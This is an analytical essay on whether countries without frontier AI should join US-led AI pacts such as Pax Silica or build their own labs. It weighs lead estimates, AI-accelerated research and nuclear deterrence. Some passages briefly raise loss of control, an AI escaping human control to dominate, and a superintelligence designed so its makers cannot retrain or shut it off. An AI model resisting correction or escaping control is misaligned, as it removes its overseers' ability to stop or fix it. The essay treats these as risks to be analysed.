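# Can AI Security Pacts or National Frontier Labs Prevent One Power's Dominance, and How Does the Answer Change the Risks?

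## The choice facing countries without frontier AI

The most capable AI comes from a handful of American companies, with Chinese companies some months behind. Every other country can get AI of that quality only if those companies sell it or give it away. A growing body of work in foreign policy and AI safety is about whether these countries can stay independent if AI keeps improving, and much of it presents two options. They can join a security pact, in which a state gives the leading AI power support or resources in return for protection or access to AI. Or they can build their own frontier lab, an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

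The choice looks urgent because of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. It is still hypothetical. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many leaders of frontier labs expect today's methods to keep paying off, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years, and that other researchers are more sceptical. For anyone who takes the prospect seriously, the case for joining or building runs like this:

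1. Some state, directly or through its companies, will have superintelligence before the others.
2. Superintelligence will decide economic and military strength, so a state without it cannot resist a state that has it.
3. A country stays independent only if it can resist the strongest states itself or has the protection of a state that can.
4. Therefore a country that neither has superintelligence nor enjoys the protection of a holder loses its independence.

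The argument leaves out neutrality, wealth and a good conventional army because premise 2 implies that they would be worthless. It depends almost entirely on that premise, which its defenders mean literally. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines the United States producing 99 per cent of world GDP, with the middle powers "left in the dust". *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes how such a lead could arise: once AI does most AI research, the best AI also improves fastest, so the leader pulls further ahead until it holds a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to overrule every rival.

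Countries face a milder version of this choice even without superintelligence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". A country that adopts American or Chinese AI lets the supplier read its data, set the prices it pays and cut it off, as Washington briefly did to foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026. A country that holds back to avoid these risks falls behind in productivity, science and arms.

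### Who has frontier AI in late 2026

Segal names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds, however, that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could be as much as nine months, and points to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs.

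Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. By their figures, the United States had nearly fourteen times as much as the other six G7 members combined.

Those six are typical middle powers, meaning states with economic or technical weight but no frontier AI developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that such a state's laws can govern how companies deploy a frontier model, but not its creation. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is about countries such as Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and blocs like the EU. Britain is an awkward case because DeepMind is a UK-registered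 company owned by Google.

Middle powers do have one cheap source of good AI, which is open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can download a model, adapt it and run it at home, where nobody abroad can switch it off. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, in July 2026, and most corporate work does not need the smartest model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which affect a state's security most directly.

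### Joining, building and the ground between

Each course can take more than one form. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes a full version of joining, in which a state commits itself to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Forethought wants the middle powers to bargain harder. It argues that the United States needs its allies' chips and equipment to beat China, and that the allies should be willing to turn to Beijing if Washington refuses them access. It does not recommend that they build their own frontier AI, because catching up looks too hard.

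Leicht answers in *The Moonshot* that commercial logic stops mattering once a government treats a frontier model as a strategic asset, one it needs to avoid depending on whoever else has one. Abecassis and colleagues also want countries to build frontier AI, but jointly. They compare four ways to get advanced AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national champion and forming a multinational partnership. In their comparison, only the partnership is both competitive and sovereign. Since they are advocating for the partnership, the comparison is best read as a statement of what one would have to achieve.

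A country that joins an AI security pact depends on its patron in ways that better terms cannot remove. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The ally is safe only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war on the way and then does not turn on the ally, which would have no recourse. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being met, the ally would be safe about 41 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the case against joining, because a great-power war or a runaway AI would also ruin countries outside the pact, including those that built their own labs. The risks specific to joining are that the patron loses the race or breaks its word.

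Others reject the dilemma. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, disputes the premise that frontier models are core to all value and argues that plans to integrate with American labs would lead to further capture. Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* holds that middle powers don't need to win a race they were never going to win. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends building enough capacity, choice and bargaining power at selected points in the supply chain, above all in industrial AI, to keep dependence from becoming subordination. This is sensible advice for the milder dilemma, but it would not protect anyone if premise 2 is true, because a superintelligent rival presumably would not need what middle powers supply, such as European hospital software.

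Much therefore depends on how fast AI advances and how far behind the alternatives are. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) build the scenarios in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* on these two variables, and call the gap between the best systems and cheap substitutes the "frontier premium". The dilemma is most severe in their Chokepoint World, where progress is fast and the premium is large. A chokepoint is a step in the AI supply chain that few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly replace. In this scenario, a country without one has little to bargain with.

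AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that middle powers must pick a patron if Washington and Beijing treat their best models as weapons and restrict access to them, but need only a good source of revenue if the two treat AI as something to sell, like oil. Governments have to choose before they know which situation they face. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that this uncertainty can raise tensions even if superintelligence is far away.

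### What "unipolar" and "multipolar" run together

Writers call a race or its outcome unipolar (sometimes "monopolar") when one actor dominates, and multipolar when several have comparable power. These terms are used for three separate quantities: how many developers are racing, how far ahead the leader is, and how power is distributed after the race. People confuse these quantities, usually by assuming that a race among several developers will end with power divided among several actors.

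A close race between two AI developers can end with one winner if AI takes over the research. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B, and human researchers at each lab double the capability of their models every year. A's models are then about 19 per cent more capable, a difference most customers hardly notice. Then A's models take over its research, and their capability starts to double every month. When B reaches the same point three months later, A is still three months ahead, but its models are now eight times as capable as B's. A would win the race if that advantage were enough to cripple B's data centres or outbid B for every new chip.

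The numbers in this example are invented, and real capability is not one quantity that doubles. If B steals A's methods, or if A runs short of chips, the gap stays small. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats it as a serious possibility that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. The example also shows why a lag in months is a poor measure of the capability gap unless we know how fast capability is growing. By the same arithmetic, the four months that separate open-weight models from the frontier amount to a gap of about 26 per cent at the slow pace and a factor of sixteen at the fast one.

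In the reverse case, one country pulls far ahead but leaves others their independence. Forethought describes a scenario in which the United States designs its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The US economy would outgrow all others, but people elsewhere could still be rich in absolute terms and govern themselves. Forethought acknowledges that this commitment would bind only if Americans could not retrain, switch off or replace the system, which would amount to permanently transferring military and political power to an AI.

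The winner does not have to be a state either. Astralis Foundation says a company or a small group of individuals could hold power that no one else could check. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds the AI itself, which could end up at the top of the hierarchy if it escaped human control.

Countries without frontier AI can join a security pact or build their own lab. A new lab in Europe adds a developer but may not change the leader's lead. If allies instead send chips and researchers to the United States, they lengthen the American lead without changing the number of developers. Neither option determines who holds power afterwards.

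### Accident, war and lock-in

Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China: being overtaken by the rival, triggering a war, and losing control of the AI. The first is a danger from one competitor's point of view. A middle power will probably be overtaken whoever wins. For that country, and for the world as a whole, it is more useful to ask what the winner will do next and whether anyone can ever undo it, which makes the list of dangers slightly different.

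Accidents include serious harm that nobody intended and, at the extreme, loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Racing makes accidents more likely because it gives developers a reason to skimp on safety. War between great powers could start if a state expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage and attacks before that happens. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is likely at present, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both front-runners have nuclear weapons, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Value lock-in means that one set of values or institutions becomes permanent or nearly so. Forethought describes a world dominated by one country as having a single point of failure, because if that country's political system fails, the failure is global.

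A measure that reduces one of these dangers can increase another. Strong middle powers make lock-in less likely because no single government decides everything, but Forethought concedes that several comparable powers are also more likely to fight, race, and struggle to contain threats such as engineered pathogens. A cautious developer with a long lead has more time to test its systems, but its rivals also have more reason to fear what comes after the tests.

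Even openness can lead to war. Rendall and colleagues worry that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so two states might go to war each believing that it would win. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes the opposite case, in which the laggard sees the leader's programme clearly, learns that its own position will worsen if it waits, and attacks. Inspections meant to prevent accidents would give the laggard that knowledge, which could provoke an attack unless the inspections came with some assurance about what the leader will do with its lead.

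Some measures might lower all three risks at once. The obvious candidate is slowing the race in a way both superpowers could verify. Forethought lists pressure for a pause among the possible benefits of stronger middle powers.

### Preventing dominance or preventing the race

"Preventing a monopolar race" can therefore mean keeping any single state from becoming dominant, or it can mean stopping or at least slowing the race itself. A European or allied frontier lab, if it works, helps prevent dominance by adding a competitor. A pact that puts every ally's chips and talent behind the United States adds no competitor and may shorten the race, but it accepts American dominance and gives China a reason to hurry.

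A moratorium might serve both aims. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Critics reply that each state would do better by continuing while the others stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question whether that is in a state's interest. The answer matters a great deal to middle powers. If one superpower honoured a moratorium and the other secretly broke it, the second would continue without its main rival, and countries that had given up both their pacts and their own labs would have nothing to fall back on.

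## Whether a lead in AI becomes lasting dominance

A superpower that raced on alone would threaten other countries' independence only if its lead grew into power they could not resist. The argument that it would has four steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research.
2. The developer with the best AI then improves fastest, so its lead widens.
3. The leading state turns that lead into industrial and military power.
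4. Its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, can no longer resist it.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) gives the purest form of the argument. It assumes that states fail to coordinate on preventing dangerous AI, that the superpowers put government money and security behind their race to superintelligence, and that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines who prevails. Under these assumptions, the race can end in three ways: one side gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, humans permanently lose control of a powerful AI, or a state that is behind starts a major war to stop the leader in time. The model has no outcome in which several states reach superintelligence and balance each other, because once AI does most of the research, the leader's advantage "can only grow".

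The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about access to AI, because the country with the best AI will obviously win if AI decides everything. That assumption is reasonable only if all four steps hold, and in the model it applies only to a world in which AI automates AI research. If progress stalls before that point, the future becomes much harder to predict, although weaker AI might still upset the nuclear balance or deprive middle powers of their diplomatic leverage.

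### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and more recent tests have found similar gaps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model on cyber tasks, along with GLM-5.2, which CAISI considers probably the best open-weight model at the time of its release. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the two performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Epoch AI puts the lag for open-weight models in general at four months, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and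 GPT-5.5.

Other measures make the lead look trivial. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7 per cent gap between the best American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 per cent for June, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3 per cent for October. These percentages are compatible with a lag of half a year or more, because months of progress may add only a few points near the top of a test. If the best model scores 90 out of 100 and its rival scores 87, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the rival makes 30 per cent more mistakes.

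The size of the gap also depends on the task, so a Chinese model can lead at building websites and still trail in the cyber skills that matter to a defence ministry. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

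Even for a single task, the measured lag depends on how it is calculated. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two earlier American models. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counting from the weaker American model gives one lag, counting from the stronger gives another, and fitting a smooth curve through all the scores gives a third. Public models may also be the wrong ones to compare, because companies have more powerful models internally than the ones they sell, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a quote in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The true American lead is therefore larger than the public one, unless Chinese companies' internal models are just as far ahead of their public ones. Six months is a reasonable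 working estimate of the public lead, within a range of about four to nine months.

### Whether AI research speeds itself up

The best evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own development comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

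AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Developers improve their models by using more training compute and by finding better algorithms, and AI mainly speeds up the search for algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half to two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

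Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that speed takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share of the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find over time, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

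Even if AI does most of the research, progress accelerates only if better AI adds research faster than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the amount of research AI can do each month, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If one doubling takes twelve months, the next takes nine and the one after that just under seven, and the intervals keep shrinking until progress hits some other limit. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the last, the intervals lengthen from twelve months to eighteen and then to twenty-seven.

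Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding neither a bottleneck nor diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Judgment is the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Developers can train AI well on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. If humans still have to make these choices, they will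 limit the pace of research however fast AI does the rest.

AI research has sped up, mostly because of AI, and nobody knows how far the speedup will go. That is enough reason to take the feedback loop seriously, but it doesn't show that the leader's advantage can only grow.

### Whether the lead widens

METR's latest measurements can be used to estimate the size of a lead. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled human, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached 27 hours for the best public models. A developer six months behind is 1.67 doublings behind (6 ÷ 3.6), so its models can handle tasks about 31 per cent as long, or roughly 8.5 hours.

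If both developers continue at this pace for a year, the leader will reach about 272 hours and the follower about 86. The difference in hours will have grown tenfold, but the follower will still handle tasks 31 per cent as long as the leader's. Under steady exponential growth, a constant lag in months means a constant relative lead. The relative lead grows only if progress accelerates or the follower falls further behind in months. The table gives the follower's task length as a share of the leader's for three lags and three rates of progress.

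| Follower's lag | Task length doubles every 12 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 79% | 46% | 21% |
| 6 months | 71% | 31% | 10% |
| 8 months | 63% | 21% | 5% |

These shares are more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the human completion times could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. Even if the doubling time were off by 10 per cent in either direction, a developer six months behind would manage between 28 and 35 per cent of the leader's task length.

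Task length is still an imperfect measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection by comparing projections based on METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant overestimate would not change the ratio between leader and follower, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October. If task length in real work doubles only once a year, a follower six months behind can handle tasks 71 per cent as long as the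 leader's.

The follower's lag in months might also grow, because it has fewer chips. The United States had about five times China's compute in 2025. In Cotra's model, a follower with as much research labour as the leader but a fifth of the compute for experiments would improve its algorithms about 45 per cent as fast. In practice it would also have less labour, since AIs that do research run on chips.

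So far, however, the lag has not grown. The midpoint of UK AISI's range for the lag fell from eight months in 2025 to five and a half in 2026. METR estimates that progress across all developers became 1.4 times as fast over roughly the same period. Five and a half months of progress at the new pace equals 7.7 months at the old one, so the capability gap has hardly changed. This comparison is rough because it combines a cyber test with a general index, but it does not support the claim that a leader's advantage can only grow. Defenders of the claim can reply that it applies only once AI has automated the main bottlenecks in research, which has not happened yet.

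### How followers keep up

Followers have kept pace partly by copying, and distillation is the best-known method. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's AI. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 does so badly at cyberattacks. A distilled model learns only from the outputs of the model it copies, and the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. For the same reason, a leader can prevent distillation entirely by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling access to them.

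Spies could also steal a model's parameters. A successful theft would close the gap immediately, but the thief would still need chips to run the model at scale and would not automatically get its successor. Published methods help a follower catch up more slowly, but it spends almost nothing to learn what worked and doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Leading companies now guard this knowledge closely. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

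A toy model helps show when copying is enough to keep a follower close. One unit is a month of the leader's progress at its current pace. The leader gains one unit a month, the follower gains half a unit through its own research, and copying closes one-fourteenth of the remaining gap each month. The gap settles at seven units, where copying offsets the half unit a month that the leader would otherwise add to its lead. If the leader doubles its pace while the follower's own research stays the same, the gap settles at 21 units. If the leader also makes copying half as effective, it settles at 42.

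In this model, the gap grows forever only if the leader keeps accelerating or prevents all copying. But a gap that levels off at 42 units may still be decisive. For middle powers, the size of the gap when AI starts to determine military strength matters more than whether it eventually stops growing.

### From better models to industrial and military power

Even if the lead becomes very large, the leading state still has to use it to change something outside its data centres. Cyberattacks are the fastest way because they need no factories. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. The two best models completed the whole attack in six and seven out of ten attempts. Unlike a military target, however, the network had no active defenders.

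Most other forms of military power require machines, and the United States does not start ahead in making them. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, and The Next Web reports that it also leads in energy infrastructure. Forethought considers it unclear which country will develop superintelligence first, and which would win a subsequent industrial explosion, in which AI and robots build factories that make more robots. If the United States had a ninth of China's robots and doubled its stock every year, it would need more than three years to reach China's present level, much longer than a six-month software lead. Superintelligence might make American robots multiply much faster, but China would have some years to build a superintelligence of its own or copy the American one.

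Adoption also takes time. An army has to buy a new weapon, test it, train people to use it and change its plans before it benefits. A long delay gives followers a chance to catch up if the gap is closing, but it offers little protection against a leader whose AI keeps accelerating, because the gap will have widened by the time the leader's army is ready.

### Whether nuclear weapons still deter

Political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive even an enormous lead in AI. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or beats humans across most tasks. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or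 intercept every one that survived. The defender can make both harder with decoys, random movements, several kinds of delivery system and command systems isolated from outside networks. The attacker also can't test its plan on the real target. Fearon concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Even a near-perfect first strike would not rule out nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37 per cent of the time. The other 63 per cent of the time, it loses at least one city unless it can shoot down the surviving weapons.

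The chances need not be independent, because a superintelligence would presumably look for one flaw that disables the whole force, perhaps in the command system. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers it possible that even weaker AI could undo mutual deterrence. A superintelligence might also find a way around each of Fearon's countermeasures. The point about testing is stronger, because however good the attacker's simulations are, its leaders would have to risk their own cities on an untested plan. They might trust the plan anyway, and Karl Mueller, in the same volume, warns that a rival's fear of such a strike could cause a war even if the strike would fail.

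Fearon's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the leader could conquer everyone, but a country can be dominant without conquering others. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation against an invasion, but not against a rival that stops selling it AI models or whose economy grows ten times as fast. Fearon expects the main danger to come instead from AI helping small groups make weapons of mass destruction and helping hostile actors break down social cohesion. Most middle powers, including Germany, Japan, Canada and South Korea, also have no nuclear weapons of their own, though Britain and France do.

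### Where the join-or-build dilemma holds

The four steps get progressively weaker. AI is already accelerating AI research, the relative lead seems roughly stable so far, industrial power takes years to build, and nuclear-armed states could probably still deter an invasion. A middle power still has to decide what to do if the lead does widen. The matrix that Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy published through the Carnegie Endowment in October 2026 is useful for this decision because it does not require a forecast. Its two variables are the speed of frontier progress and the frontier premium.

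In their Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a few make large gains from huge amounts of compute, prevent distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States maintains its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. As models acquire serious military uses, Washington restricts access to the models far more tightly than it did in June 2026. This is close to the world that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes, and the dilemma holds here except for countries that control something the leader needs and, as far as invasion is concerned, countries with nuclear weapons.

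The other three scenarios are called "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage". Judging by the names, the first presumably combines fast progress with a small premium. A country in that position can download models nearly as good as the best, so it can do without a patron or a frontier lab if it has chips, electricity and a willingness to reorganise its economy quickly. It also needs others, at present mostly Chinese companies, to keep publishing good models.

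"Tiered Access" would then be the world of slow progress and a large premium. Exclusion from the best models would put a country at a serious disadvantage, but it would have years to bargain or build, and the leader could not turn a few months' lead into an overwhelming one. "Adopt for Advantage" would be the world of slow progress and a small premium, where the dilemma disappears. A government that spent tens of billions on a frontier lab there would probably have done better to help its hospitals and factories use existing AI.

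Late 2026 has features of more than one of the four scenarios. Progress is fast by METR's measure, but the premium is small for building websites and large for hacking. A middle power may therefore face the dilemma in defence long before it does in commerce. It also can't count on the premium staying the same. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy point out that their two variables are not independent, because progress that depends on ever more compute may be both fast and hard for others to match.

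This is why they recommend looking for chokepoints, which they consider valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones. A national frontier lab is a riskier hedge because it would be most valuable in Chokepoint World, where secrecy, export controls and the need for vast compute would also make it hardest to build. Joining a pact avoids the difficulty of building a lab, but it leaves the ally relying on its patron's promises when the patron least needs the ally.

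## Security pacts with the United States: their terms and record

The United States has signed three joint declarations about AI with other governments since December 2025 and has a separate deal with the United Arab Emirates. These agreements are the closest things to an AI security pact. None of the declarations contains a promise that an ally could enforce. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners, including allies, from Anthropic's two best models, and the ban was still in force when 35 governments signed the second declaration.

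### What a full pact would contain

A pact that protected a country from being left behind would need at least five things:

1. **Access to models.** The ally's government, companies and researchers can use the patron's best models, including any that are not on public sale. The patron can suspend access only for stated reasons and with notice.
2. **Compute.** The ally gets a fixed amount of chips or data-centre capacity, preferably on its own territory.
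3. **Defence against AI-enabled attack.** The patron uses its AI to find weaknesses in the ally's networks, warns of attacks and helps to repel them.
4. **A voice in decisions.** The patron consults the ally before it releases, restricts or deploys a model that affects the ally's security.
5. **Penalties for breach.** The patron loses something it values if it breaks its word.

Chatham House recommends a version of the first item to any country that aligns itself with a superpower. The two countries would sign an agreement that sets out each side's obligations, guarantees access, settles who controls data and states when the arrangement may be suspended. The suspension terms matter most. If the patron can suspend access whenever it sees a threat to national security, the guarantee is worth very little, because the patron would give that reason for a suspension anyway.

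Some of these items can partly replace others. An ally with its own data centres can run open-weight models if it loses access to the best closed ones, and an ally that hears of a restriction months ahead has time to prepare. Nothing can replace the fifth item. No court can force a superpower to share its AI, so any penalty has to come from the ally's own leverage.

### The three Pax Silica texts

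The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, leads it. Washington picks members largely for what they can supply. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) counts eleven early signatories, including Japan and South Korea for their chip factories, Australia for its minerals, and the UAE and Qatar for their energy and capital. By August 2026 the group had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Canada and Mexico were not members.

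The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Governments choose such verbs to avoid creating legal obligations, whereas treaties normally use "shall". The text has no procedure for ratification, disputes or withdrawal. Its strongest commitment on access is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This commits them only to trying, and the text does not define a trusted partner. The signatories also stress the need to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control", so Washington could cut off an ally on those grounds and still claim to be honouring the declaration.

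The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 governments signed at the second Pax Silica summit on 25 June 2026, is even looser. The signatories "express our desire", "explore opportunities" and "aspire". They support a "pro-growth regulatory environment", hope to export AI systems together, and intend to expand access to compute, without specifying whose compute or how much. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* quotes Helberg's summary that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

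Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the following week. The declaration is more specific than its predecessors about what its members should protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on the State Department's release, describes two categories:

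- sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage
- critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms

The signatories also plan five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. One passage comes close to the language of an alliance, affirming that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". This requires no more than keeping watch, whereas an alliance treaty would state what each member must do if another is attacked. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes the document as political cooperation, without treaty-like obligations or automatic trade bans.

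The table sets the three texts against the five items.

| | Model access | Compute | Defence against AI-enabled attack | Voice in decisions | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Signatories will "endeavor" to give it to trusted partners | An area for cooperation | Cooperation on protecting technology and infrastructure | None | None |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | Cooperation on "trusted" models, open and closed | Intention to expand access | None | None | None |
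| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Recognised as important | Cooperation on supply chains | Joint protection of supply chains, with no stated duty to help a member under attack | Working groups, with no say over models | None |

Pax Silica's non-binding text can still matter if governments act on it, but it has produced little so far. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also invited bids of up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed winner. Bean, who supports the initiative, saw "few tangible outcomes" by August. Bean thought the cargo system, one of the most concrete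 projects, could help enforce export controls on AI chips, so it would help Washington track where chips go.

The Atlantic Council reports that signatories receive "concierge" help with buying American AI products. But foreign companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that the Commerce Department is assembling to export complete AI systems, so allies can buy these systems but apparently can't contribute parts to them.

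Members may also have to offer land, which can be unpopular. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### China's response

The texts refer to dumping, overcapacity, economic coercion and excessive dependencies without openly targeting China. Beijing nonetheless saw China as the target. The day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, more bluntly accuses the signatories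 of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain" and predicts that excluding China will raise their costs and lose their companies a market.

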